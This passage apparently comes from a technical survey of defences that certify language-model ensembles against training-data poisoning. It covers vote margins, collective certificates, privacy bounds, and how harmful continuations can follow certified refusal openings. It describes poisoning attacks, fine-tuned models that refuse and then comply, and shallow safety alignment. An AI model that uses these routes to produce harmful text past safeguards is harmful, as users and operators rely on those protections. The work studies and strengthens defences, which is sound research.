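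When member $j$ switches its vote to $c$, the lead of $w_i$ over $c$ shrinks by $\delta_{ijc}$ votes: two if $j$ had voted for $w_i$, one if it had voted for a third option, and zero if it had already voted for $c$. At least $P-M(k)$ answers stay the same.

Finding the maximum is NP-hard, so Chen and colleagues also split the prompts into batches, solve each batch separately and add up the results. This lets the attacker choose different members for each batch, so the certificate becomes weaker but stays valid. With one prompt per batch, the method reduces to counting individual certificates. On CIFAR-10, with 50 shards and five changes, individual certificates covered 7,268 of 10,000 test images. Solving for all the images at once raised this only to 7,428 because the solver ran out of time. Solving in batches raised it to 7,854.

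The benefit tends to shrink as the attacker's budget grows. On a data set of bank customers with 20 shards, one change could alter any one of 401 predictions out of 10,000, but no more than 282 at once, 30% fewer. With five changes, the numbers were 5,314 and 5,070, a difference of under 5%. A larger budget lets the attacker choose among many more combinations of members, and one of them can usually alter most of the vulnerable predictions.

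Chen and colleagues consider collective certificates more practical than individual ones, because most research on poisoning measures how many predictions an attack changes. But a collective certificate doesn't guarantee the answer to any particular prompt. If it guarantees that 95 of 100 answers won't change, the attacker can choose which five to change, as far as the votes allow. If the attacker wants to corrupt the answer to one medical question, only the individual certificate for that question limits what they can do. Adding 900 easy prompts to the batch would raise the guaranteed percentage without making that answer any safer.

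### The collective programme for text

Ghitu and Wicker adapt this calculation to text, in one version for stability and another for targeted attacks. Both contain two errors as printed.

The first is in the objective, which counts the prompts on which the attacker removes the whole lead, so its maximum is the share of answers that change. The accompanying theorem uses the same number as the share that stay the same. Taken literally, the theorem would give a stronger guarantee as the attacker's budget grew. The certificate should be one minus the printed maximum, and the code presumably computes it that way, since the published figures fall as the budget grows.

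The second error concerns which members an attacker would gain from corrupting. The proof correctly explains that corrupting a member that already votes for the attacker's choice gains nothing. But the printed condition on $R_j$, the number of changes needed to make use of member $j$, is reversed, so it excludes every other member instead. In the laptop vote of 14, 4 and 2, this would leave the attacker only the four members that already say "No", each counting as one vote against a lead of ten. "Yes" would therefore appear safe even with all 20 members corrupted.

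Reversing the condition gives the programme that the explanation describes. For stability, this is nearly the formula above, except that Ghitu and Wicker check only the runner-up on each prompt, whereas Chen and colleagues check every rival. Checking the runner-up is enough for a single prompt, but in a collective attack the corrupted members may suit other prompts better. Suppose the votes are 8, 6 and 6, the leader wins ties, and the attacker controls one of the leader's voters and one of the runner-up's. Switching both to the runner-up produces a 7–7 tie, which the leader wins, but switching both to the third token makes it win by 8 to 7.

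For a targeted attack, the target $t_i$ has to overtake every rival at once. All corrupted members vote for it, so it wins on prompt $i$ exactly when, for every $c\neq t_i$,

$$V_i(c)-\sum_{j:\,f_j=c}a_j+b_{ic}\;\le\;V_i(t_i)+\sum_{j:\,f_j\neq t_i}a_j$$

Here $V_i(c)$ is the original number of votes for $c$, $f_j$ is member $j$'s vote on this prompt, and $b_{ic}$ is 1 if $c$ beats the target in a tie. The attacker maximizes the number of prompts on which this holds.

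The printed version replaces these separate conditions with one total, which can miss successful attacks. Suppose two tokens have 6 votes each, eight others have one each, and the target has none. An attacker who controls seven of the eight members that voted for the one-vote tokens can make the target win by 7 votes to 6. The printed test counts each of these members as one, and their total of 7 is below the threshold of about 7.3, so the test would wrongly classify the prompt as safe.

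The published collective figures should therefore be read with caution. In the table, "unchanged" rows give the share of first tokens that stay the same, followed by the stability horizon. "Unsafe excluded" rows give the share of prompts on which the attacker can't force one particular unsafe first token, followed by the average number of tokens before the attacker could make the ensemble continue an unsafe reply.

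| Guarantee and model | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=7$ | $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, OLMo-1B | 95.1%, 7.28 | 84.4%, 3.89 | 71.6%, 1.83 | 58.6%, 0.77 | 46.3%, 0.51 |
| Unchanged, Gemma2-2B | 88.4%, 6.95 | 72.9%, 3.42 | 54.4%, 1.64 | 31.6%, 0.67 | 9.4%, 0.25 |
| Unchanged, Qwen1.5-4B | 93.0%, 7.49 | 81.4%, 4.35 | 70.0%, 2.45 | 51.4%, 1.30 | 22.1%, 0.44 |
| Unsafe excluded, OLMo-1B | 100%, 26.13 | 100%, 25.61 | 100%, 24.96 | 100%, 24.23 | 99.0%, 22.85 |
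| Unsafe excluded, Gemma2-2B | 100%, 25.56 | 100%, 24.93 | 100%, 24.25 | 99.8%, 23.23 | 95.5%, 21.52 |
| Unsafe excluded, Qwen1.5-4B | 100%, 26.64 | 100%, 25.85 | 100%, 24.91 | 99.2%, 23.57 | 92.6%, 21.16 |

The collective stability figures look plausible. They are mostly slightly better than the individual ones, and the advantage disappears by $k=9$, much as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. At that budget, Gemma's collective figure is slightly below its individual one (9.43% against 9.60%), which can't happen on the same prompts. The two calculations probably used different samples, because Gemma's collective percentages all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 700 and its individual ones do not.

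The targeted figures are harder to believe, because here the advantage grows with the budget. At $k=9$, individual certificates exclude the unsafe opening on 26.2% of Gemma's prompts, and the collective certificate on 95.5%. A counting argument suggests that both can't be right:

- On 73.8% of the prompts, some group of nine members can install the unsafe opening.
- On any such prompt, at least 14.5% of all possible groups of nine can do it. The hardest case is a vote in which 17 members back the leader, none backs the target, and the target loses ties. All nine must then come from those 17.
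- A group of nine chosen at random therefore succeeds on at least 10.7% of all prompts on average, and the best group does at least as well.

The collective figure for Gemma should thus be no higher than about 89%. The same argument gives at most 93.5% for OLMo-1B and 91.1% for Qwen, and the published figures exceed both. Some of the excess could arise because the two calculations treat ties differently. The reversed condition on $R_j$ could also contribute, if it is also in the code, because an attacker who can use only members that already vote for the target will hardly ever succeed.

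Another weakness of the collective horizons is that Ghitu and Wicker certify the group of prompts separately at each token position, then combine the results into what they call a proxy. If 90% of prompts survive at the first position and 90% at the second, as few as 80% may survive at both. A sound version would count a prompt as changed if any of its first $L$ votes flips, assuming the same members are corrupted at every position. Adding up the guaranteed shares of unchanged prompts for $L=1,2,3,\dots$ then gives a lower bound on the average certified length.

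Ghitu and Wicker's main motivation is conversation. If a poisoned assistant recommends a dangerous mixture of chemicals and the user asks "Are you sure?", the attack fails unless the second answer is harmful too, so the attacker has to win two votes with the same members. But the programme treats its prompts as fixed, and the second prompt includes the first answer. To check whether the attacker can win both votes, the operator would have to put "Are you sure?" to the members after the harmful answer rather than after the safe one the ensemble actually gave. If one harmful answer is enough to hurt the user, a second turn only gives the attacker another chance.

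## How probability guarantees weaken with length

A vote certificate against four changes rules out any effect from them, and by the minimum rule this holds for 200 tokens just as it does for one, provided every vote has a wide enough margin. Sampling from a mixture only limits the probability of an effect. If an attacker controls one of 100 members, the chance of changing any one token is at most 1%, but the attacker gets several hundred chances in a reply of several hundred tokens.

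### How the chances add up

Suppose the clean and poisoned ensembles run on the same prompt with the same random choices. At each position, both pick the same member at random and use the same random number to draw a token from that member's distribution. If the texts have been identical so far and the attacker doesn't control that member, both ensembles write the same token. This has a probability of at least $1-k/N$ at each position, so the texts stay identical for $T$ tokens with a probability of at least $(1-k/N)^T$.

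An event $E$, such as "the reply contains a web address", can turn out differently only if the texts differ. Its probabilities before and after the attack therefore satisfy

$$|P(E)-P'(E)|\le 1-\left(1-\frac kN\right)^T$$

Mathematicians call this kind of side-by-side comparison a coupling. The table gives the bound for one corrupted member.

| Members | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 500 tokens |
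|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 87% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 3,900 | 0.3% | 3% | 5% | 12% |

Keeping the change below 5% over 200 tokens takes about 3,900 members. Dividing the 50,000 examples from Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment among them would give each member about 13. With four corrupted members, keeping the change below 5% takes about 15,600 members, and each would get about three examples.

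The bound is exact for some events. If the corrupted member always writes a token that no clean member ever would, the table gives the exact chance that this token appears somewhere in the reply. Other attacks are much less likely to succeed. An attack that works only at one position can succeed only if the corrupted member is picked at that position, which has a 1 in 100 chance however long the reply is.

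The bound also holds only if the attacker poisons the data without knowing the random picks. An attacker who knew them could corrupt the member that will write the first token. Vote certificates don't depend on this secrecy.

### One member for the whole response

An operator can avoid the growth with length by picking one member at random to generate the entire response. The probability of any complete text is then the average of the members' probabilities for that text. By the same argument as for a single token, no event's probability can change by more than $k/N$ at any response length.

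The drawback is that the corrupted member, when chosen, writes the whole response. The table compares the two methods for a 500-token response and 100 members, one of which is corrupted.

| Event | New member for each token | One member for the response |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted member writes at least one token | 99.3% | 1% |
| Corrupted member writes every token | $10^{-1000}$ | 1% |

An operator could also choose an interval in between. Drawing a new member every 100 tokens gives the corrupted member a 4.9% chance of writing part of the response, but that part would be at least 100 tokens long.

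The limit of $k/N$ applies to each response separately. Over 100 responses with a fresh draw for each, the chance that the corrupted member writes at least one is again 63%. The operator can make the limit cover a whole conversation by keeping the same member throughout.

Using one member per response takes little compute, because only one model has to run, but it gives up the accuracy gained by combining models. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mixture of whole texts is correct exactly as often as its members are on average.

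The same distribution over responses can also come from mixing token by token, if the weights change as the text grows. Let $p_i(y_{<t})$ be the probability that a text by member $i$ begins with the released prefix. Dividing the mixture's probability for the prefix plus one more token $w$ by its probability for the prefix alone gives

$$P(w\mid y_{<t})=\sum_i \frac{p_i(y_{<t})}{\sum_j p_j(y_{<t})}\;p_i(w\mid y_{<t})$$

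Each member's weight is thus proportional to its likelihood for the released prefix. A plain average keeps every weight at $1/N$ instead.

Suppose the corrupted member always begins with "Sure", while each of the 99 clean members does so one time in 1,000. The mixture then begins with "Sure" about 1.1% of the time. When it does, the corrupted member's weight jumps from 1% to 91%, because it gave this opening a much higher probability than the others did. If the reply begins with "Sorry" instead, the corrupted member's weight falls to zero and stays there. CP-Fuse moves its weights the other way, towards the model that assigns a lower probability to the text generated so far.

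Combining tokens and combining whole texts also give different results under other rules. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the probabilities to find people who were both. Multiplying at each token favored vague endings such as "a great guy", which start with words that suit both prompts, while multiplying the probabilities of whole endings favored "Carl Sagan". Across 200 endings, the whole-text scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's own probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is", compared with only 0.09 for the token-by-token scores.

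### Voting on sampled tokens

Sampling does not have to weaken the guarantee in this way. The members can each sample a token and then vote, but if they sample independently, their votes are split whenever several tokens are plausible. *Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) solves this with shared random draws. For each token in the vocabulary, the ensemble draws one random number $u$ from an exponential distribution. Each member divides its probability for each token by that token's $u$ and votes for the token with the largest result.

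Taken alone, each member's vote still follows its own distribution. But members with identical distributions always cast the same vote, and members at a total variation distance of $d$ agree with probability

$$\frac{1-d}{1+d}$$

If one member gives "Sorry" and "I" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.5 each, independent draws agree 50% of the time and shared draws agree 82% of the time. In one test, 512 copies of a model each read ten different private instructions and continued the same text. With independent draws, no token got more than about 17% of the votes at one point in the text, while shared draws often gave one token a majority.

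All members read the same list of numbers, so a corrupted member cannot affect another member's draw. Cohen and colleagues use this property for privacy, but it also makes the vote certificate and the minimum rule apply to the sampled reply. As with any sampled vote, the certificate covers only one set of draws.

### How privacy loss adds up over tokens

Differential privacy has to cover everything the system writes, and each token depends on the ones before it. Let $P$ and $P'$ be the output probabilities with and without one private record. If the system limits the ratio at position $t$ to $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ for every possible prefix, then

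$$\frac{P(y_1,\dots,y_T)}{P'(y_1,\dots,y_T)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{P'(y_t\mid y_{<t})}\le e^{\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_T}$$

Because each limit holds for every prefix, the limits still add up when earlier answers shape later ones or a user chooses each question after reading the last reply. At $\varepsilon_t=0.01$, a 100-token output can become up to 2.7 times as likely, and a 1,000-token output up to about 22,000 times as likely. Rényi losses of a fixed order also add up, but after conversion to an ordinary $\varepsilon$ with a small $\delta$, the total often grows more slowly than $T$.

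PMixED, which pulls each member towards a public model before averaging, fixes the total in advance and allows each token $1/T$ of it. Here $T$ counts every token the service will ever generate for all its users, so 1,024 tokens are only about five replies of 200 tokens. At order 2, with a total Rényi budget of $\varepsilon$ and all $N$ members taking part, the permitted divergence from the public model is

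$$\frac14\log\Bigl(1+N\bigl(e^{\varepsilon/T}-1\bigr)\Bigr)$$

For 80 members and a budget of 8, this is about 0.12 at 1,024 tokens and 0.0016 at 100,000. Suppose all 80 members have learned a fact and give the correct next token a probability of 100%, while the public model gives it 2%. After the pull, the ensemble gives it 7.0% at 1,024 tokens and 2.6% at 100,000. The privacy guarantee stays the same and the attacker's influence also shrinks, but the ensemble loses almost everything the members learned.

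In Flemings and colleagues' first experiments, increasing $T$ from 1,024 to 8,192 raised perplexity by only 1.6 points. Their later paper omits PMixED's results for 100,000 tokens because they were identical to the public model's. AdaPMixED avoids dividing a fixed total of privacy loss, but it can't simply stop when its measured privacy loss reaches a limit, because the stopping point would reveal something about the private data.

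### PAC-private generation

PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy instead measures how much the output reveals about a secret that the operator chose at random. It uses mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the secret. The unit here is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

The operator has to protect the same secret for as long as the service runs. This is difficult because an answer that reveals little by itself can reveal a lot when combined with earlier ones, and a user can choose questions to exploit this. In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) therefore have the operator track what an ideal observer would already believe about the secret. Before each answer, the operator sets the noise to match that belief, so that the answer adds at most $b$ nats of information about the secret. After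 $T$ answers, the total is at most $bT$.

In September 2026, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani applied this to text. Their private data consisted of 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 test records. The 128 training subsets overlap, and each record is in 64 of them. An observer knows all 128 models and tries to work out which one is real. Before seeing any output, the observer has an even chance of guessing whether a given record helped train the real model.

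For each token, the method works as follows:

1. The public model selects its 200 most probable next tokens, and each of the 128 models votes for one of them. Votes can be greedy or use shared random draws like those in *Hot PATE*.
2. If all the votes agree, the operator releases that token without noise, because it reveals nothing about which model is real.
3. If they differ, the operator takes the real model's vote and adds noise scaled to the disagreement among all the models. The voted token with the highest noisy score wins.
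4. The operator updates the observer's estimated belief and adds the token to the text.

The charge is $b$ nats for every token, even a unanimous one. The bound on total information then limits the probability $p$ of guessing a record's membership correctly:

$$p\log(2p)+(1-p)\log\bigl(2(1-p)\bigr)\le bT$$

For small totals, an attacker's advantage over an even chance is at most about $\sqrt{bT/2}$. At $b=2^{-32}$, an attacker can be right at most 51.08% of the time after a million tokens, and at most about 61% after 100 million. This guarantee also weakens with length, but the loss per token is so small that the service can run for a long time.

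Zhu and colleagues obtained the same bound of 51.08% for a million image classifications, with 87.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10. To avoid the limit on the number of answers, they also used 210,000 private answers to label public images and trained a new model on those labels. The new model could then answer any number of questions without further privacy loss.

### Why the noise cost so little accuracy

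The table shows how often each system correctly predicted the next token of held-out text. The two columns are not comparable because they use different ways of choosing a token.

| System | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-2 | 38.16% | 25.56% |
| One model trained on all the private articles | 43.92% | 31.49% |
| PAC method without noise | 42.81% | 30.68% |
| PAC method at $b=2^{-32}$ | 42.44% | 30.57% |

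With greedy votes, the private method kept 74% of the gain from fine-tuning, and with sampled votes it kept 84%. Most of the loss came from training each model on only half the data.

All 128 models cast the same greedy vote at 83% of positions, which therefore needed no noise. At the others, the noise was overwhelming. Suppose a share $q$ of the models votes for one token and the rest for another. The real model's vote puts its token ahead by 1, and while all models are still equally likely to be the real one, the noise in that lead has a standard deviation of

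$$\sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)}{b}}$$

For an even split at $b=2^{-16}$ this is 181, so the result is practically a coin toss. Tightening the budget further changes almost nothing, which explains why accuracy stayed flat from $2^{-4}$ to $2^{-32}$.

Coin tosses did little harm here because the votes they replaced were usually wrong. In the sampled test, at 70% of the positions where the models disagreed, none of them voted for the correct token. Where at least one model did, the majority was right only 52% of the time. The models in a stronger ensemble would probably disagree less often, but the majority would be right more often when they did, so each coin toss would do more harm.

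Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also estimated that the system actually leaked about 17% of the information charged, probably because unanimous tokens reveal nothing but are still charged $b$. Repetitive text can make such measurements look better than they should. With greedy votes, the output fell into loops, and unanimity rose from 83% in 16-token texts to 96% in 256-token texts, because any model can continue a loop. The public model looped just as much. Shared random draws brought repetition close to the level of human text.

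### The comparison with PMixED

In their comparison with PMixED, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani limited an attacker's success at guessing membership to at most 73.1% for both systems, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 1. They measured how much of each ensemble's headroom, its improvement over the public model, remained after adding privacy protection. For PMixED, they converted $\varepsilon$ to a Rényi budget in two ways, one strict and one more generous.

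| Total tokens | PAC method | PMixED, generous | PMixED, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.4% | 55.7% | 33.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.0% | 37.0% | 23.3% |
| 10,000 | 98.1% | 19.3% | 8.9% |
| 100,000 | 98.0% | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% |

The 98% is higher than the 74% and 84% above because its baseline is the method's own ensemble without noise, not a model trained on all the data. PMixED performed worse as $T$ grew, partly because its best settings used fewer and fewer members. At a million tokens, the public model alone made 85% of the predictions under the generous conversion and 98% under the strict one.

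The small data set may have disadvantaged PMixED, because its best settings at this privacy level always used the maximum of 32 members. The guarantees also differ in strength, since differential privacy holds for any data set in the worst case, while the PAC bound is an average that depends on the random choice of the real model.

### Memorised text can still appear

The system can hide whether a record was in the training data and still repeat that record. The 16 test records contained strings planted to check for this, but the models did not memorise the strings well enough to vote for them, even when a string appeared 64 times. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani therefore made the 64 models trained on a record vote for its planted token.

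Without noise, the output revealed almost perfectly whether the real model had trained on the record. At $b=2^{-16}$, the system released the token 49% to 51% of the time if the model had trained on the record and about 51% if it hadn't, so an observer could learn nothing from seeing the token. It still appeared in about half the trials, as expected from the coin toss for an even split, but each trial released only one token. If half the models opposed each token of a 20-token passage, the whole passage would appear only about once in a million attempts.

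A poisoned record can affect the output in the same way as a memorised one. If it makes the 64 models it helped train vote for a harmful token among the public model's 200 candidates, that token has about an even chance of appearing. Even a single corrupted model could have almost the same effect. By the formula above, a token with one vote against 127 would appear about 49% of the time at $b=2^{-16}$. In a plain average of 128 models, one corrupted model can add less than one percentage point to any token's probability.

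## How harmful text can follow a certified opening

A certificate for an opening limits how far an attacker can change those words. It does not show that the words were right to begin with, or that the rest of the reply will be. In the shop's reply about opened laptops, "Yes, you can return it within 14 days", the certificate against four changes covered the words as far as "within". The reply can still go wrong in several ways even if the certificate is valid.

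The clean ensemble may already be wrong. If the shop has cut its deadline to 7 days but every training example still gives 14, all 20 members might vote for "14". The certificate then protects the outdated answer against nine changes.

The certified words may also fit either a good ending or a bad one. For example, "Yes, you can return it within" can be followed by the right deadline or the wrong one. Ghitu and Wicker similarly point out that whether a reply giving cleaning advice starts with "You" or "To" has no bearing on whether the mixture it recommends is dangerous.

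The certified prefix often ends at a close vote, where the attacker can choose the next token from those whose targeted radius is within the budget. Two changes were enough to turn "14" into "30". Turning it into a number that no member voted for would take at least six changes.

Once "30" is in the text, the members trained on clean data read it too and might go on to explain how to book a return in the fourth week, so the attacker may have to win only one vote.

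Finally, the ensemble can produce the same harmful content in different words. Certifying it against "within 30 days" gives no guarantee against "within a month".

### Single tokens that change the outcome

How much these gaps matter depends on how strongly the early words of a reply determine the later ones. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They took one answer to a question, replaced each token in turn with other likely choices, and sampled new continuations from each replacement. For one trivia question, the most likely outcome was the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until token 34, where it changed to Mia Sara. They found such forking tokens in many answers across seven tasks. Some were punctuation marks or a choice between "that" and "who".

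Small newer models behave similarly. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a school mathematics problem in which a comma after "There are 4 friends" led the model to leave the birthday host out of the count. When the next word was "invited" instead, the model included the host and got the right answer. In *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026), changing "analyze the position" to "analyze the step" led a model to recommend a different chess move, although the two answers stayed much the same for many tokens after the change. These cases are hand-picked and don't show how often such small changes lead to a different answer.

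A certified prefix of six to eight tokens would end long before token 34. Forks may also be easy to attack. Two tokens are likely at a fork, so the members' votes may well split, and a split vote takes few changes to overturn.

A model's training data can determine what it writes after a neutral opening. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first words of a response and let the base model Olmo-3-7B continue. When the response began with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", 0.2% of the model's answers to unsafe requests were harmful. Changing the punctuation and spacing around "Okay" raised this to 42.4%.

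To find out where such effects come from, Wang and colleagues edited 10 billion tokens of data from a late stage of pretraining and retrained the model. Replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout raised the model's accuracy on math problems after the opening "Chicken" from 2.4% to 37.2%. In another version, they also put "Okay" where short training documents had the label "Question:". After the opening "Okay", this model wrote a new question instead of solving the one it was given, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

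Someone who controls the training data can therefore leave an opening unchanged and alter what follows. But these edits covered a whole corpus, far more than any poisoning budget considered here, and they affected pretraining, which the certificates assume is clean.

### What follows a refusal

Refusals are the openings that operators most want to protect, and a model that nobody has attacked usually keeps refusing once it starts. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models without safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and Gemma-7B 85.4%. When they supplied a short refusal opening, such as "I cannot", the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the wording. Base models have already learned from ordinary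 text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to comply.

Models that reason before answering also tend to settle early on whether to refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, cut off the reasoning of four open models at various points and sampled several final answers from each point. After the first 20% of the reasoning, answers sampled from the same point generally agreed on whether to refuse.

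A classifier that used only the first token of the model's reasoning did little better than guessing at predicting whether the model would refuse. One that used the model's internal state at the same point was 76% to 88% accurate, with refusals and compliant answers weighted equally. Certifying the first token would therefore provide little information about the final decision.

Refusals are much less reliable in models that an attacker has altered. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, made two altered versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on only ten examples each. The examples for one version paired harmful requests with compliant answers, and those for the other gave the model a new identity. The researchers had the original, safe model write five refusals to each of a set of harmful instructions. They then cut these refusals off at different lengths, up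 to 50 tokens, and had the altered models continue them. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the completions were unsafe.

Leong and colleagues report a normalised unsafe rate, the number of unsafe completions with a refusal opening divided by the number without one. For the model trained on harmful answers, this rate was still about 50% after a 50-token refusal. For example, if the model gave unsafe answers to 80% of the instructions without the opening, it would give them to about 40% with it. The model with the new identity did worse. Adding standing instructions to behave safely helped both models only slightly.

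Even a model that strongly favors opening with a refusal can go on to write harmful text. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which studies harmful fine-tuning of models that write code, scored how strongly a model favored opening with a refusal. Of the 32 requests that scored above 0.9 out of 1, 22 still led to harmful text. *No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning can produce models that open with a refusal and then comply.

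### What carries over to an ensemble

All of these experiments used single models, so the altered model wrote every token after the opening. In an ensemble of 20 with four corrupted members, the other 16 also receive "Sorry" as input and vote on the next token. Most of them would probably continue the refusal, as the base models did in Qi and colleagues' test. If the 16 agree on a token, four corrupted members that would comply cannot outvote them.

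The corrupted members can change the output only at a position where the clean members disagree. For example, "Sorry" can begin either "Sorry, I can't help with that" or "Sorry for the delay, here are the steps". If some clean members already choose "for" as the next token, the attacker may need only a few more votes to make it win. All 20 members must then continue from "Sorry for", which can lead to the second reply.

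The attacker already has four votes at that point, so a harmful continuation needs support from only 7 of the 16 clean members to win an absolute majority. The clean members are also likely to react alike, because they all come from the same base model. If one tends to continue from a bad token, most of the others probably do too, and voting does not correct an error they share.

If the poison reaches most of the shards or the base model itself, the results for altered models apply much more directly, but such attacks are outside the certified budget.

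### How deep safety training reaches

Whether clean members recover from a bad token depends partly on their safety training. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models at each position of a harmful reply and found that they differed mainly in the first few tokens. The more of the harmful reply was already written, the more often the safety-trained models continued it, from almost never to more than half the time. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

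*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why safety training can be shallow. After a few words of refusal, the base model already predicts the rest of the refusal well, so training on those later words changes the model little. The analysis covers direct preference optimization, the method Ghitu and Wicker used to train their 20-member ensembles, so those members' safety training is probably shallow too.

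The same tendency to continue the current text can also make a model abandon a refusal that is well under way. Lyu and colleagues placed a short harmful passage after part of a refusal, and two safety-trained models continued the harmful text in more than 75% of cases. Neither model had been poisoned, so this is the closest evidence on how clean members might respond. But the passages were at least ten tokens long, and an attacker would have to win the vote on every token to insert one into an ensemble's reply, unless clean members began to vote for the harmful tokens themselves.

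Further training to return to the refusal lowered the rate for one of the models to below 6%. Other recent methods also reach deeper into a response:

- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe reply, ordinary training made each token about 27 times less likely on average than in the model without safety training. Staged training made it about 8,100 times less likely.
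- *SAVeR²* (2026) trains the model's reasoning about safety. On harmful requests, its predictions remain clearly different from the base model's throughout the response, not just at the start.
- *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request and then write a token that states its decision. By design, this token largely determines the rest of the response.

In an ensemble, a decision token of this kind would make the certificate for one vote much more informative. An attacker could also concentrate on that vote, so the design helps only if the members agree by a wide margin.

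Deeper training also has limits. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that models trained to refuse in the middle of a response did so only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens of harmful text. Their alternative requires no change to the training. At regular intervals, they insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, which prompts the model to reassess the request. Most well-aligned models then refused more than 95% of the time, even deep into a harmful reply.

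An ensemble could vote at such checkpoints on whether to stop. The usual margin rule would certify that decision, but only for the text actually written.

### Certifying against a named phrase

Besides protecting the opening, an operator can try to rule out a particular harmful phrase. Let the phrase consist of the tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$, and let $r_i$ be the targeted radius of $t_i$ when the members read the prompt followed by $t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}$. To make the ensemble begin its reply with the phrase, the attacker has to win all $T$ votes. The number of changes needed is therefore at least

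$$\max(r_1,\dots,r_T)$$

If a poisoned ensemble writes the phrase, its members receive exactly these prefixes and each $t_i$ wins its vote. Each win takes at least $r_i$ changes, so the whole phrase takes at least as many changes as the largest radius $r_i$. If any one token's radius exceeds the budget, the attacker cannot make the ensemble write the phrase.

Suppose the 20 language models in a museum's assistant answer a question about opening hours, and the operator wants to exclude the false answer "Closed on Mondays". This target loses any ties.

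| Text so far | Votes for the next token | Target | Targeted radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | The 12, It 5, Closed 3 | Closed | 5 |
| Closed | on 14, every 4, for 2 | on | 0 |
| Closed on | Sundays 18, Mondays 1, public 1 | Mondays | 9 |

The vote on "Mondays" is enough to rule out the phrase for any attacker who can make up to eight changes. "On" has a radius of zero because it wins without any attack.

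Ghitu and Wicker instead take the minimum of the radii, as they do for stability. The minimum is right for stability because changing any one token changes the text. For a named phrase, it is still a sound lower bound but can be much too low. In the museum example it is zero, so it gives no protection. The same will happen with most natural phrases, since they usually contain a word that is easy to predict from the words before it.

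Even the maximum can be too low, because the attacker must win every vote with the same corrupted members. In the earlier example of a collective certificate, five members voted on three questions, and one corrupted member could reverse any single answer but not all three. If the three questions were successive tokens of a phrase, each token would have a radius of one, but the whole phrase would take two corrupted members.

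As with single tokens, the guarantee for a list of phrases is only as strong as the guarantee for its weakest entry. A different wording, such as "Shut every Monday", needs a separate calculation. So does "Please note: closed on Mondays", because the members would read different words before "closed on Mondays". To exclude a phrase anywhere in a reply, the operator would have to consider every text that an attacker could place before it.

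### How long the targeted certificates lasted

Ghitu and Wicker tested targeted certificates on longer text with the same three ensembles. Each prompt in their data comes with a helpful but potentially unsafe answer, which they used as the text to exclude. At every position, they assumed that the ensemble had already written the unsafe answer up to that point and calculated how many changes would make it write the answer's next token. They consider this assumption overly conservative, since an attacker would first have to make the ensemble write the earlier tokens.

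The result, called the validity horizon, is the average number of tokens before an attacker can make the ensemble continue the unsafe answer. The horizons in the table use a separate certificate for each prompt. The collective certificates reported earlier gave longer horizons.

| Model | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=7$ | $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 20.78 | 19.67 | 19.34 | 14.69 | 9.21 |
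| Gemma2-2B | 20.49 | 19.09 | 18.45 | 13.12 | 8.19 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 25.43 | 23.87 | 21.84 | 14.72 | 8.56 |

These horizons are several times longer than the stability horizons, but the certificate excludes only the exact next token of one particular answer, so a horizon of 20 tokens does not guarantee 20 harmless tokens. If a bad cake recipe reads "add a cup of salt and stir", an ensemble that has written "add a cup of salt" and continues with "then mix" satisfies the certificate, although the cake is just as salty. Ghitu and Wicker therefore overstate the guarantee when they call the certified text "provably harmless".

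The horizons also look too long for what they are supposed to measure. Lyu and colleagues found that after the first few words of a harmful reply, two base models gave the actual next token a probability of roughly 0.5 on average. If the members' vote matched the unsafe answer at only a third of positions, the first match would come after two tokens on average. An unsafe token that wins the vote without an attack has a radius of zero, so the horizon should end there.

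Two problems in the paper could explain the difference. The printed definition of the horizon uses the last position at which the next token is out of reach, but the text describes the length before the first failure. The printed formula for the targeted radius is also wrong, giving at least nine instead of zero for "on" in the museum example. If the code contains either error, the horizons at small budgets may mostly reflect the length of the unsafe answers. That would fit how little the figures change between $k=1$ and $k=5$.

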